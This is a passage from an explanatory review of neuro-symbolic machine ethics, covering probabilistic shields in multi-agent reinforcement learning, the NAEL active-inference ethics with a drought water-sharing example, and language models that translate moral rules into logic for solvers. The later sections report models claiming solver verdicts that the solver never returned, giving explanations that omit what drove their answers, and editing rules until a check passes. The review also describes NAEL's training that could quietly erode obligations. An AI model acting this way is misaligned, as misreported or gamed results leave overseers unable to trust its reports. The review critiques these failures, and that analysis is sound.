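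These results are weak evidence about noise, though. Yang and colleagues argue that rounding the sensor readings harms safety, but the rejecting shield averaged 0.55 with noisy sensors and 0.58 with perfect ones. Sensors that are right 99% of the time may be too accurate for the rounding to matter. Car Racing suggests a different explanation, which is that the sensors don't register the car's momentum, so a shield that treats their readings as certain can still be wrong. Even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield led to more violations there than no shield.

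The training penalty also accounts for part of the success. In the easier Stars game, reweighting alone gave a violation score of 0.29, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.01. With a very heavy penalty, the score rose to 0.50 and the agent collected few stars. Yang and colleagues chose the α with the fewest violations for each version of each game, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

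### The cost of looking further ahead

The guarantee covers one state at a time, so the shield can still make a whole run less safe. Suppose that action A has a safety of 1 now but leads to a state where every action has a safety of only 0.1, while B has a safety of 0.8 now and leads to a harmless state. An agent that picks either with equal probability gets through both steps safely with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. The shield accounts only for the first step, so it raises the probability of A to 0.56, which reduces the probability of getting through both steps safely to 0.41.

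A designer can write later steps into the program, at a price. Before it can answer questions, ProbLog compiles the program into a circuit of logical and arithmetic operations. Compiling happens once, and the time for each later calculation grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. But the circuit itself grows very fast, as Yang and colleagues measured in Pac-Man:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time to compile (s) | Time to evaluate (s) | Violations |
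|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – |

Looking two or three steps ahead helped a lot. At four steps, one evaluation took 27 seconds, so 600,000 consecutive evaluations would take about 190 days. Even a single 27-second evaluation would be too slow in the case of the child on the scooter. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) use a different kind of circuit that scales the same way. Its size can grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, but each later calculation takes time proportional to that size.

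*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the larger circuits by using a neural network to estimate long-term safety. The agent chooses among whole behaviours, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The safety of a behaviour is the product of the safety of its steps, averaged over the ways it could unfold, so five steps with a safety of 0.9 each give 0.59. The ProbLog program computes the safety of each step, and the neural network learns from experience to estimate the averaged product. People can therefore read the rule for a step, but not the reasons for the estimate used to choose a behaviour.

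They tested this in a simulated city, with ten runs per setting, correct rules and noise-free sensors. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move regardless of what it chose, like a car that brakes too late. Shielding whole behaviours cut violations by 98% compared with the one-step shield if the network had trained beforehand, and by 75% if it learned during the runs. On a larger map, agents with the one-step shield broke few rules but never learned to reach their destination. The shield may not be the cause, since unshielded agents that chose one move at a time also failed to learn this.

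None of this limits the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total probability of disaster below a limit and leave alone every policy that already respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the deadly door only in the first room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms is certain to end in disaster. When an agent in the first room reaches for the deadly door, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow some unacceptable ones. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does offer a strict guarantee that holds throughout training, but its shield requires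 advance knowledge of how actions affect safety.

### Why other learners are hard to predict

Cyclists at the kerb might change their habits in response to the robots. When several agents learn at once, they keep adapting to one another throughout training, so each agent's own behaviour helps change what it is trying to estimate.

The simplest of Chatterji and Acar's games, Stag Hunt, shows where this can lead. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. These are the payoffs for one hunter, worked out from the scores and equilibria that Chatterji and Acar report:

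| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 5 | −1 |
| Hunt a hare | 3 | 2 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, the stag is worth 5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1 and the hare is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2. The stag is better only if q is above 0.6. Two beginners who choose at random have q = 0.5, so each finds that the hare is worth more, 2.5 against 2. Each therefore hunts the stag less often, which lowers q for the other, and they end up hunting hares for 2 points each instead of the 5 each could have had from the stag.

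Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter could do better by changing strategy alone. In a third equilibrium, both hunt the stag 60% of the time and earn 2.6 on average. Chatterji and Acar use shields to steer learners towards one equilibrium rather than another. Each agent has its own ProbLog program, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

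### Rules that already contain the answer

In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop while a pot of money grows. Whoever stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half minus 1. If nobody stops, they share a much larger pot. A player who expects the other to stop next turn should stop now, and by that reasoning the first player should stop immediately.

Markov Stag Hunt moves the hunt to a 5-by-5 grid with one stag and two plants, and lasts 200 steps. An agent earns 2 for harvesting a plant and 10 for catching the stag together with the other agent, and loses 2 for trying to catch it alone. The strong shield has three rules: an agent that is not near the stag should go towards it, an agent that is near it should wait if the other agent isn't, and both should hunt if both are near. The weak shield has only the last rule.

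| Game | Rules | Return without shield | Return with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Don't hunt hares | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt the stag 60% of the time | 1.99 | 2.63 |
| Centipede | Don't stop | 42.8 | 100.5 |
| Markov Stag Hunt | Weak shield | 16 | 80 |
| Markov Stag Hunt | Strong shield | 16 | 393 |

All the figures are averages over five training runs, which is few for learners whose results vary this much. The unshielded Centipede score of 42.8, for example, has a standard deviation of 35.8. But the scores of 5.00 and 100.5 have a standard deviation of zero, and more runs would not change them. The rule "Don't hunt hares" gives hare hunting a safety of 0 and stag hunting a safety of 1, so the reweighted probability of hunting the stag is 1 whatever the network has learned. A one-line program without any learning would score the same. These two results confirm that the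 shield enforces its rule, but they don't show that agents can discover cooperation or that reasoning with probabilities helped them.

The second row of the table is a better test of the probabilistic part. In this test, the shield compares an agent's last 50 choices with the 60/40 mix and treats an action as less safe the further its frequency is from the target. The agents came close to the intended mix, but they earned about half as much as they would have by always hunting the stag. The shield therefore steers agents to a mediocre equilibrium as readily as to a good one, so someone has to know beforehand which equilibrium is better.

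In Markov Stag Hunt, the rules often permit more than one move, so the agents do have something to learn. Without a shield, they mostly harvested plants. With the weak shield, they harvested just as many plants and occasionally caught a stag, and with the strong shield they hunted stags most of the time. But the strong shield is practically a description of how to hunt, and Chatterji and Acar did not compare their trained agents with untrained ones that follow the same three rules and otherwise move at random. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 393 is due to learning. The rules also depend only on where the other agent is, not on predictions of what it believes or will do next.

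Chatterji and Acar also report a safety score for each shielded agent, but it measures how well the agent obeys its own shield's rules, which is easier when the rules are laxer. Agents with the weak shield scored 0.96 and those with the strong shield 0.95, although the second group cooperated far more. The returns are a more independent measure, at least in games where cooperation raises them.

The formal guarantee is also relative. Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe, by that agent's own rules, as the same policy without the shield. This follows directly from the result for one agent. The guarantee does not ensure that any particular step will be safe, or that the agents' actions will be safe in combination. It also does not compare the agent with one trained without a shield, which would have learned a different policy. Chatterji and Acar add that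 the shielded policies are strictly safer whenever one of the original policies breaks its rules. This is not quite right, because if all of an agent's actions have a safety of 0.5, reweighting leaves its policy unchanged.

### Shielding only part of the group

On a real pavement, a company can put shields on its own robots but not on the cyclists or on a competitor's robots. Chatterji and Acar studied mixed groups with a public goods game. Each player has some coins and decides whether to put them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. With n players, the payoff for player i is:

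(f / n) × total contributions + whatever player i kept

Suppose that five players have ten coins each and f is 2.5:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends up with | Everyone else ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | – |

Everyone is better off if all contribute, yet each player gains five coins by keeping their ten coins. This conflict exists whenever the multiplier f is between 1 and the number of players. In the experiments, f varied randomly from round to round around a fixed average.

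In a two-player version, the shield steered agents to act on the average value of f they had observed so far, rather than its value in the current round. They should contribute if the average was above 1 and otherwise keep their coins. The rule applied more firmly when the current f was close to the average. Shielded agents behaved more steadily than unshielded ones, who contributed when f happened to be high. Chatterji and Acar describe this as guiding agents to the expected equilibrium, but when the average is between 1 and 2, the rule has players contribute even though they would do better by keeping their coins.

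With five players, they shielded between none and all of them, using a rule that made the shielded agents always contribute. When the average f was between 1 and 5, shielding more agents increased both cooperation and the average reward. The shielded agents' own contributions would raise both even if the other agents didn't change their behaviour. In the table above, when two shielded players contribute and the other three keep everything, the group's average rises from 10 coins to 16. The two contributors end up with 10 coins each, the same as if nobody had contributed, while the other three have 20 each.

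The shields also affected the unshielded agents, but this effect depended on shared parameters. Each agent has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates future rewards. The agents either kept both networks separate, shared only the reward-estimating network, or shared both. Cooperation was generally highest when they shared both, because what the shared network learned from the shielded agents' experience also changed how the unshielded agents acted. In Markov Stag Hunt with five agents, shielding two made a large difference when the agents shared both networks. Without any shields, sharing did not help, and the agents that shared both networks performed worst.

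This finding is useful to someone who runs a fleet of robots and wants to put shields on only some of them. It has little bearing on a competitor's robots, which do not learn from the same network. Sharing the network also spread the habit of contributing when the average f was 0.5, where every coin in the pot loses half its value and the group as a whole ends up poorer.

Shared networks can also spread defection. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents, all learning through a single network, play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid, without shields. In this game each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. The more random actions the agents took early in training, the less they cooperated afterwards, on average over 30 runs. The network gradually stopped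 distinguishing the value of cooperating from the value of defecting. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, weakened this trend, but those agents cooperated much less to begin with. Chatterji and Acar's groups had at most five members, so their result may not hold for a large fleet.

### A cooperator among exploiters

A shield that forbids keeping coins, hunting hares or stopping makes an agent cooperate unconditionally. Chatterji and Acar did not set out to test how such an agent fares against others that have learned to exploit it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) did test unconditional cooperators, though without shields. In one of its games, two players repeatedly divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. A programmed cooperator that asked only for its fair share earned 68.3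 on average against a player that always asked for everything, which earned 141.7. Two greedy players earned 82.5 each, so the cooperator would have done better by being greedy too.

In a second game, the players were language models that could send each other messages before dividing coins. Models trained to maximise the joint reward earned 49.9 each against one another, but only 17.5 against greedy models, which earned 50.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model pursued its own reward, consistently produced greedy players. A shielded cooperator should therefore expect to meet greedy players among agents that are not all shielded.

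To remedy this, Piche and colleagues used a training method that rewards reciprocity, so that a model cooperates with cooperators and stops when the other side turns greedy. In the first game, these models earned 109.8 among themselves and 82.0 against a greedy player, which earned 86.5. When the researchers trained a new model to exploit a reciprocating one in the second game, it learned to cooperate instead, because cooperating earned the most. However, two of the method's eight training runs produced greedy models. The reciprocating models also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 against their 102.7 in the first game. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also aims to draw cooperation out of a partner that would otherwise defect.

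A ProbLog program could express reciprocity readably, for example as "keeping your coins is unsafe unless the other player kept theirs last time". In the two-player public goods game, the agents already observe each other's last move, so the shield would need only one more fact. Probabilities might help if that observation is unreliable. If there is a 30% chance that the other player kept their coins, then keeping coins in response is safe with probability 0.3, and an agent that was otherwise equally likely to keep or contribute its coins would keep them about 23% of the time. Chatterji and Acar did not try such a rule. It would work less well in a larger group, where an agent that withholds its coins to punish one free rider also reduces the payout to everyone who contributed.

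For many ethical rules, retaliation would be wrong anyway. If teenagers learn that delivery robots always give way and start blocking them for fun, deliveries will be late, but a robot that pushed back would be much worse.

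## Water in a drought: an ethics built on reducing uncertainty

The shields in the stag hunts and public goods games used probabilities to estimate whether an action would break a rule. In Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic (NAEL), an ethical agent should reduce uncertainty itself. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) define ethical behaviour as minimising unpredictability and harm for all agents, whether human, animal or artificial. Their example is an agent that shares out water during a drought. They call the example a simplified simulation but report no measured results, so it only illustrates how they intend the agent to choose.

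### Surprise and free energy

NAEL builds on active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, an organism constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the mismatch between its model and the world. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, explains that the organism can do this either by changing its model, as when someone looks again at what seemed to be an apple and sees a frog, or by changing the world, as when someone opens a window in a hot room.

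The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. This is often too hard to calculate, because the agent would have to consider every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation. It therefore minimises variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give this formula, among others:

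F = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − log P(o)

Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s. P(s | o) is the true posterior, the belief the agent should have after applying Bayes' rule to the observation o. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. For distributions q and p, it is the sum of q × log(q / p) over all the possibilities.

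Suppose a village tap runs dry, and the agent's model had given a burst pipe a probability of 0.1. The tap runs dry with probability 0.9 if the pipe has burst and 0.1 if it hasn't, so the overall probability of a dry tap is 0.18, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of a burst pipe to 0.5. If the agent keeps its old belief of 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 and the surprise is 1.71 (using natural logarithms), which add up to a free energy of 2.08. Changing the belief to 0.5 removes the divergence but not the surprise. To avoid such surprises in future, the agent has to do something about the pipe.

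Lerma and Peñaloza write an equivalent formula correctly, but they describe it as only the divergence between the belief and the true posterior, which leaves out the second term. If divergence were the only term, an agent that correctly believed everyone was dying of thirst would have nothing left to reduce.

### Goals in the form of predictions

To plan, the agent also needs a score for observations it hasn't made yet. The standard score is expected free energy:

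G = D(predicted observations ‖ preferred observations) + ambiguity

The preferred observations form a probability distribution that gives high probability to whatever the agent should bring about, so a goal is expressed as a prediction. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state of the world, for instance because a water meter is faulty. *Active inference* (2019) points out that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference distribution, so the method is closer to expected utility than it looks.

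Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) show in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that expected free energy rewards an agent for gaining information, while the natural projection of free energy into the future penalises this. Lerma and Peñaloza cite this work and want their agent to explore, for example by moving its sensing drones. But read literally, their formula takes the plain average of free energy, which discourages exploration.

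### Three layers and three logics

NAEL's agent has three layers. In the perception layer, neural networks build a model of the world from sensor data, which may include signals that people can't perceive. The ethical reasoning layer removes actions that break a norm or are too likely to break one. From the remaining actions, the action selection layer picks the one with the lowest global expected free energy:

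G_global = E[F₁] + E[F₂] + … + E[F_N] + F_env

Each of the first N terms is one agent's expected free energy, and F_env represents uncertainty about the environment. The agent has to estimate the other agents' terms from its own models of them.

The reasoning layer, which is entirely symbolic, combines three logics:

- Deontic logic expresses duties. The formula ¬w(today) → O(aw(tomorrow)) means that if a community has no water today, the agent must allocate it some tomorrow.
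- Standpoint logic represents conflicting perspectives. The formula □₁p ∧ □₂¬p means that p is beyond question from the first standpoint and its opposite is beyond question from the second. This is consistent, although p ∧ ¬p is not. NAEL's own notation for "p holds from agent i's standpoint" is From(Aᵢ, p).
- Subjective logic describes an opinion by belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, where b + d + u = 1. It can distinguish evenly balanced evidence (0.5, 0.5, 0) from no evidence at all (0, 0, 1).

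Lerma and Peñaloza connect the three logics loosely because a tighter combination might be undecidable, meaning that no program could answer every question posed in it. Each logic works separately and passes its results on, which may lose some information. *Automating Reasoning with Standpoint Logic via Nested Sequents* (2022) explains that standpoint logic can identify what is undisputed and compare what follows from each perspective. However, it doesn't determine whose perspective should take priority.

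### Two ways to share the water

In the imaginary Arid Valley, the agent each day divides a limited water supply among two communities, C1 and C2, and a wildlife sanctuary. Lerma and Peñaloza compare two allocations. A1 gives 70% to C1, 30% to C2 and nothing to the sanctuary. A2 gives 40% to each community and 20% to the sanctuary. They suggest that A2 may have the lower global expected free energy because it preserves biodiversity, but they don't calculate it.

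The following numbers are invented. Each community might suffer a serious shortage, and the sanctuary, which serves as the environment term, might collapse. The preference distribution gives each of these outcomes a probability of 0.1, and there is no ambiguity. For C1 under A2, the score is 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.9) = 0.31.

| | Chance of bad outcome, A1 | Score, A1 | Chance of bad outcome, A2 | Score, A2 |
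|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| C2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sanctuary | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total (rounded after adding) | | 1.41 | | 0.36 |

A2 has the lower total, so the agent chooses it. Now suppose the agent is indifferent to the sanctuary's survival, so the preference distribution gives collapse a probability of 0.5. Chances of collapse of 80% and 20% then both score 0.19. The totals become 0.24 for A1 and 0.50 for A2, so the agent chooses A1 and the sanctuary gets no water, even though the forecasts haven't changed.

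Giving one community more extreme preferences can also reverse the choice. If C1's preferences assign a shortage a probability of 0.001 and all other preferences keep their original values, the totals are 1.77 for A1 and 2.14 for A2. C1 then gets its 70%, although its people need no more water than before. NAEL has no common scale for comparing the parties' preferences, so whoever models C1 has a lot of influence over the result.

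The divergence also penalises plans that are safer than the preference distribution. In the table, C1 has a 10% chance of a shortage and gets a perfect score of 0, but removing the risk would worsen its score to 0.11. A designer can shrink this effect by setting the preferred chance of a shortage much lower. But if the preferred chance is exactly 0, every plan with any risk of a shortage has an infinite score, so the agent can't rank those plans.

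### Predictable disasters

A disaster that is certain to happen is perfectly predictable, so the ethics have to come from the agent's preferences. Critics of active inference similarly object that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would stay in a dark room forever (the "dark room" objection). *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent with this problem. It prefers whatever its model can predict, so it stays where it expects the least surprise. Lundh replies that surprise depends on the model. Human models include a preference for light, so a person in a dark room would turn on the lamp, while some animals are suited to caves. This answers the objection to the theory, but it also means that reducing uncertainty doesn't by itself favour good outcomes over bad ones.

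Lerma and Peñaloza model the sanctuary's ecological stability as the entropy of its species distribution, which measures how evenly the animals are spread across species. Four equally common species give an entropy of log 4, or 1.39, while a single surviving species gives 0. A diverse sanctuary therefore needs high entropy, but entropy is also a standard measure of the uncertainty that NAEL is supposed to reduce. The designer would have to specify the preference for diversity separately.

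Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that there has been little research on how to choose such preferences. They gave agents on a three-by-three grid the same destination but different preference distributions, and tested ten agents with each. When the distributions strongly favoured a particular square at every step, all ten agents reached the destination in every episode from the eighth onwards. When the distribution specified only the destination, agents failed more often, but they learned more about the grid and eventually found all six routes.

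Sensible preferences don't guarantee good management. In *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference*, Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues (2024) simulated a single agent whose food supply shrank when it ate and grew when it didn't. The agent strongly preferred to be full and planned three steps ahead. If it couldn't update its model of the world, it starved, either by avoiding food or by eating everything. If it could learn, it soon survived the full run. Adding a strong preference for ample food reserves didn't save the agent that couldn't learn, which stopped eating as supplies ran low and usually died quickly. The simulation is much simpler than the valley, since nobody competes for the food and the supply can always recover.

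### Adding up everyone's interests

NAEL's sum also has a relative that researchers have tested. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents this objective, which it tries to minimise:

(1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

With λ = 0.5, an agent ranks its actions as it would under an equal sum. The agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0. G was essentially the negative expected payoff. When the agents had the same λ, both cooperated in about half of the rounds at λ = 0.4 and in more than 80% at λ = 0.5.

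An agent that counts both payoffs equally should cooperate whatever its partner does. Cooperating raises the joint payoff from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if it defects. Such an agent is easy to exploit. When an agent with λ = 0.6 played one with λ = 0, the first cooperated, the second defected, and the second scored 5 points more per round. Predicting the partner better would not have helped the first agent, because its λ was fixed. A community in the Arid Valley might exploit NAEL in a similar way by exaggerating how badly it would suffer from a shortage.

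### Obligations that can give way

NAEL's rules are supposed to remove violations before the agent compares the remaining actions. Yet Lerma and Peñaloza say the agent should choose A2 if its total is lower, even if A2 conflicts with short-term obligations. If A2 did conflict with them, the reasoning layer should already have excluded it.

The one stated norm causes no conflict, since both allocations give both communities some water. A norm requiring that C1 get at least half of the water would cause one. NAEL would then have to exclude A2 regardless of its total, or weigh the obligation along with other considerations. A defeasible rule could state an explicit exception, for example that C1's share may fall below half if the sanctuary would otherwise collapse, but this first version of NAEL doesn't include such rules.

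The treatment of poor data is more troubling. Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that the agent may lower C2's ethical priority in proportion to u if C2's data are very uncertain. Suppose C2's water meters are broken, and the agent's opinion that C2 faces a shortage is (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The agent could then cut C2's priority by 60%. The poorest communities are probably the most likely to have broken meters.

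Standard subjective logic handles missing evidence better. It adds a base rate a, the probability to assume in the absence of evidence, which NAEL's three numbers leave out. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the resulting probability as:

P = b + a × u

If 80% of communities run short in a drought like this one, C2's probability of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78. More uncertainty moves the estimate closer to the base rate, as *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The agent would therefore treat C2 much like a typical community in a drought, and it should also get the meters repaired.

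Training could weaken the obligations too. NAEL updates its parameters θ, including the weights of obligations, by this rule:

new θ = θ − η × gradient of expected global free energy

The gradient shows how free energy changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Lerma and Peñaloza want this flexibility so that the agent can respond to cultural and environmental change. But if an obligation to C2 keeps total free energy higher, each update will weaken that obligation slightly.

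They also let the preferences shift with the context, so the agent could lower its total by changing a preference instead of the outcome. Under A1, the sanctuary's 80% chance of collapse adds 1.36 to the total. If the preferred chance of collapse drifts from 0.1 to 0.8, that score falls to 0 without any water reaching the animals. A designer could prevent this by keeping the preferences and the most basic obligations out of training, but this would make the agent less adaptable. Lerma and Peñaloza acknowledge that formal safety guarantees for such an agent remain an open problem, especially while its ethical goals are imprecise.

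### Why not copy human morality?

Lerma and Peñaloza have serious reasons for not starting from human moral judgements. Artificial agents may perceive and process the world so differently from people that rules based on human experience suit them badly. Human-centred ethics may also neglect other species. The animals in the sanctuary can't state their interests, so an agent that copied people's judgements would protect them only as much as people cared about them. Because NAEL's total depends on which agents are present, NAEL could also adapt to different cultures more easily than Delphi, which learned mostly from annotators in the United States.

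But people still have to choose the sanctuary's preference distribution, write the norm about going without water and decide whose free energy to include. Lerma and Peñaloza want to include all agents, but this is difficult. According to Lundh, active inference is supposed to describe even bacteria, which also have to keep themselves within a range of preferred states. If every organism's free energy counted equally, the vastly more numerous bacteria in the reservoir would outweigh the people of the valley, and it would be wrong to chlorinate the water.

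## Language models that translate moral rules into logic

Lerma and Peñaloza wrote NAEL's norm about water directly in logic, and people wrote or structured nearly all the rules in the earlier systems too. A language model can do this work instead. It reads a body of rules and a description of a situation and turns both into formal statements, a task called autoformalization. In an example from *PolicyKG* (2026), "Students must register before classes begin" becomes:

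∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes)))

In words, for every x, if x is a student, x is obliged to register before classes. A solver then derives a verdict from these statements. The language model only has to translate, whereas the learned model in Delphi Hybrid supplied moral verdicts. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on written cases from medical ethics, law and company policy.

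### Why use a solver at all

A language model can also answer a moral question in plain English, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind its answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people, who are mostly at stage 4. Each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, and some gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned how mature moral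 reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way.

The stage scores are weak evidence for this, because a moral philosopher would probably also score 5 or 6 on every dilemma, and that wouldn't show that she wasn't reasoning. The mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. Kasat and colleagues cite better evidence from earlier experiments, in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had determined their answers.

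A solver's derivation produces its verdict, so the explanation can't be disconnected from the verdict in this way. This holds only if the solver actually runs. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate contract clauses into logic and told them to report the solver's verdict. The models often reported verdicts that the real solver, Z3, did not return. The rate ranged from 15% for one model to 53% for another, whose rate falls to 29% when translations that never ran are excluded.

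### From house rules to a verdict

Suppose that a care home has two rules for its robot:

- Do not enter a resident's room without consent, unless the resident has fallen.
- Help any resident who has fallen.

Mr. Novak has fallen in his room and hasn't consented to anyone coming in. To find out whether the robot must go in, a language model might write:

1. ¬consent ∧ ¬fallen → F(enter)
2. fallen → O(help)
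3. fallen ∧ ¬consent

The solver derives O(help) from the second and third statements. It can't derive O(enter), because nothing connects helping with entering. The program sends this failed step back to the language model, which adds the missing link:

4. help → enter

If the robot can't help without going in, and it must help, then it must go in. The solver now derives O(enter).

Suppose instead that the language model had missed the exception and written the first rule as ¬consent → F(enter). The robot would then have a duty to enter and a duty not to, and the solver would report a contradiction. The right repair is to restore the exception. But the language model could also get rid of the contradiction by changing the other rule:

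1. ¬consent → F(enter)
2. fallen ∧ consent → O(help)

These rules are consistent, so the solver accepts them and produces a valid proof that the robot must stay out, which leaves Mr. Novak on the floor. The rules are still wrong, but because of the feedback, the solver can no longer detect the error.

Missing an exception is a realistic mistake. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) describes models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 applying the general rule in a legal provision while silently skipping an exception nested inside it. The models were better at finding the relevant text than at working out which clause it limits.

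### Four logics for medical ethics

The choice of logic matters as well as the translation. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, compared four logics on the same task. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows, all in English. A language model translates them, and a theorem prover called Isabelle checks the grammar, looks for contradictions and tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the language model revises the explanation, up to three times. The logics were:

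- First-order logic, which has no built-in notion of obligation. A designer has to add even the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- KD, the standard deontic logic, which includes that principle.
- DDLE, which adds conditional obligations, written O(ψ/φ) for "if φ, then ψ is obligatory". It ranks possible situations from best to worst, so it can express contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the one about the white fence.
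- Carmo and Jones's logic, which also separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen now that someone has broken a duty.

Farjami and colleagues wrote or adapted 103 cases, 47 of them about medical ethics. The rest cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and notions such as obligation and necessity. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the prover accepted an explanation.

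| Logic | All cases, GPT-4o | All cases, DeepSeek | Ethics, GPT-4o | Ethics, DeepSeek | Common sense, GPT-4o | Common sense, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 39.8 | 42.7 | 12.8 | 14.9 | 80 | 90 |
| KD | 77.7 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 68.1 | 50 | 70 |
| DDLE | 51.5 | 60.2 | 38.3 | 53.2 | 60 | 70 |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 66.0 | 50 | 40 |

First-order logic did very badly on ethics and best on common sense, although there were only ten common-sense cases. KD came first overall, but with GPT-4o it beat Carmo and Jones's logic by only three cases out of 103, and Carmo and Jones's logic did better on ethics. KD may also have had an advantage because no category is devoted to contrary-to-duty obligations, which the last two logics were designed for. Both language models are now old, so the differences between logics are more interesting than the absolute scores.

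These percentages don't measure correct moral judgements. The system receives the conclusion in advance, and the language model can add premises until the proof works. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to prove is that you ought to give it. Only Carmo and Jones's logic succeeded. GPT-4o had added the premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing through life-saving treatment takes precedence. In the logic, this became roughly:

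O(treat / refusal not autonomous)

The formula omits the life-saving benefit and the idea of precedence. Read as a general rule, it would require doctors to treat every confused patient who refuses, even if the treatment does little good. It gives a plausible answer in this case, so someone who looked only at the verdict wouldn't notice the omissions.

Farjami and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They make claims only about what explains a given decision, not about how anyone should judge the cases. But they don't report testing the system on conclusions it should fail to prove. Running each case again with the opposite conclusion would be useful, because a system that can invent premises might prove that too.

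### Finding the principle that applies

Deriving a verdict from a principle is only part of moral reasoning. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) describe what a model would have to do to help people think through moral problems. The model would first list the possible actions and their likely consequences, then turn abstract values, such as loyalty, into precepts for the particular situation and check the consequences against them. The researchers don't give the model fixed precepts such as "do not lie", because they doubt that any precept holds everywhere.

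Suppose a nurse finds out that a colleague is stealing painkillers from the ward. Loyalty might mean keeping quiet, persuading the colleague to get help, or reporting the theft for the patients' sake. If someone supplies the precept "report anything that endangers patients", a solver can apply it to this case, but it can't determine that loyalty requires reporting the theft.

Galatolo and colleagues tested open models on deductive and abductive moral reasoning and found them weaker at abduction. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* defines deduction as applying rules to reach a conclusion, and abduction as looking for the most plausible hypothesis. Finding the precept that fits a situation seems closer to abduction. If so, a solver takes over the deduction, which language models already do better, and leaves the abduction to them.

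### Taxes, baggage fees and housing law

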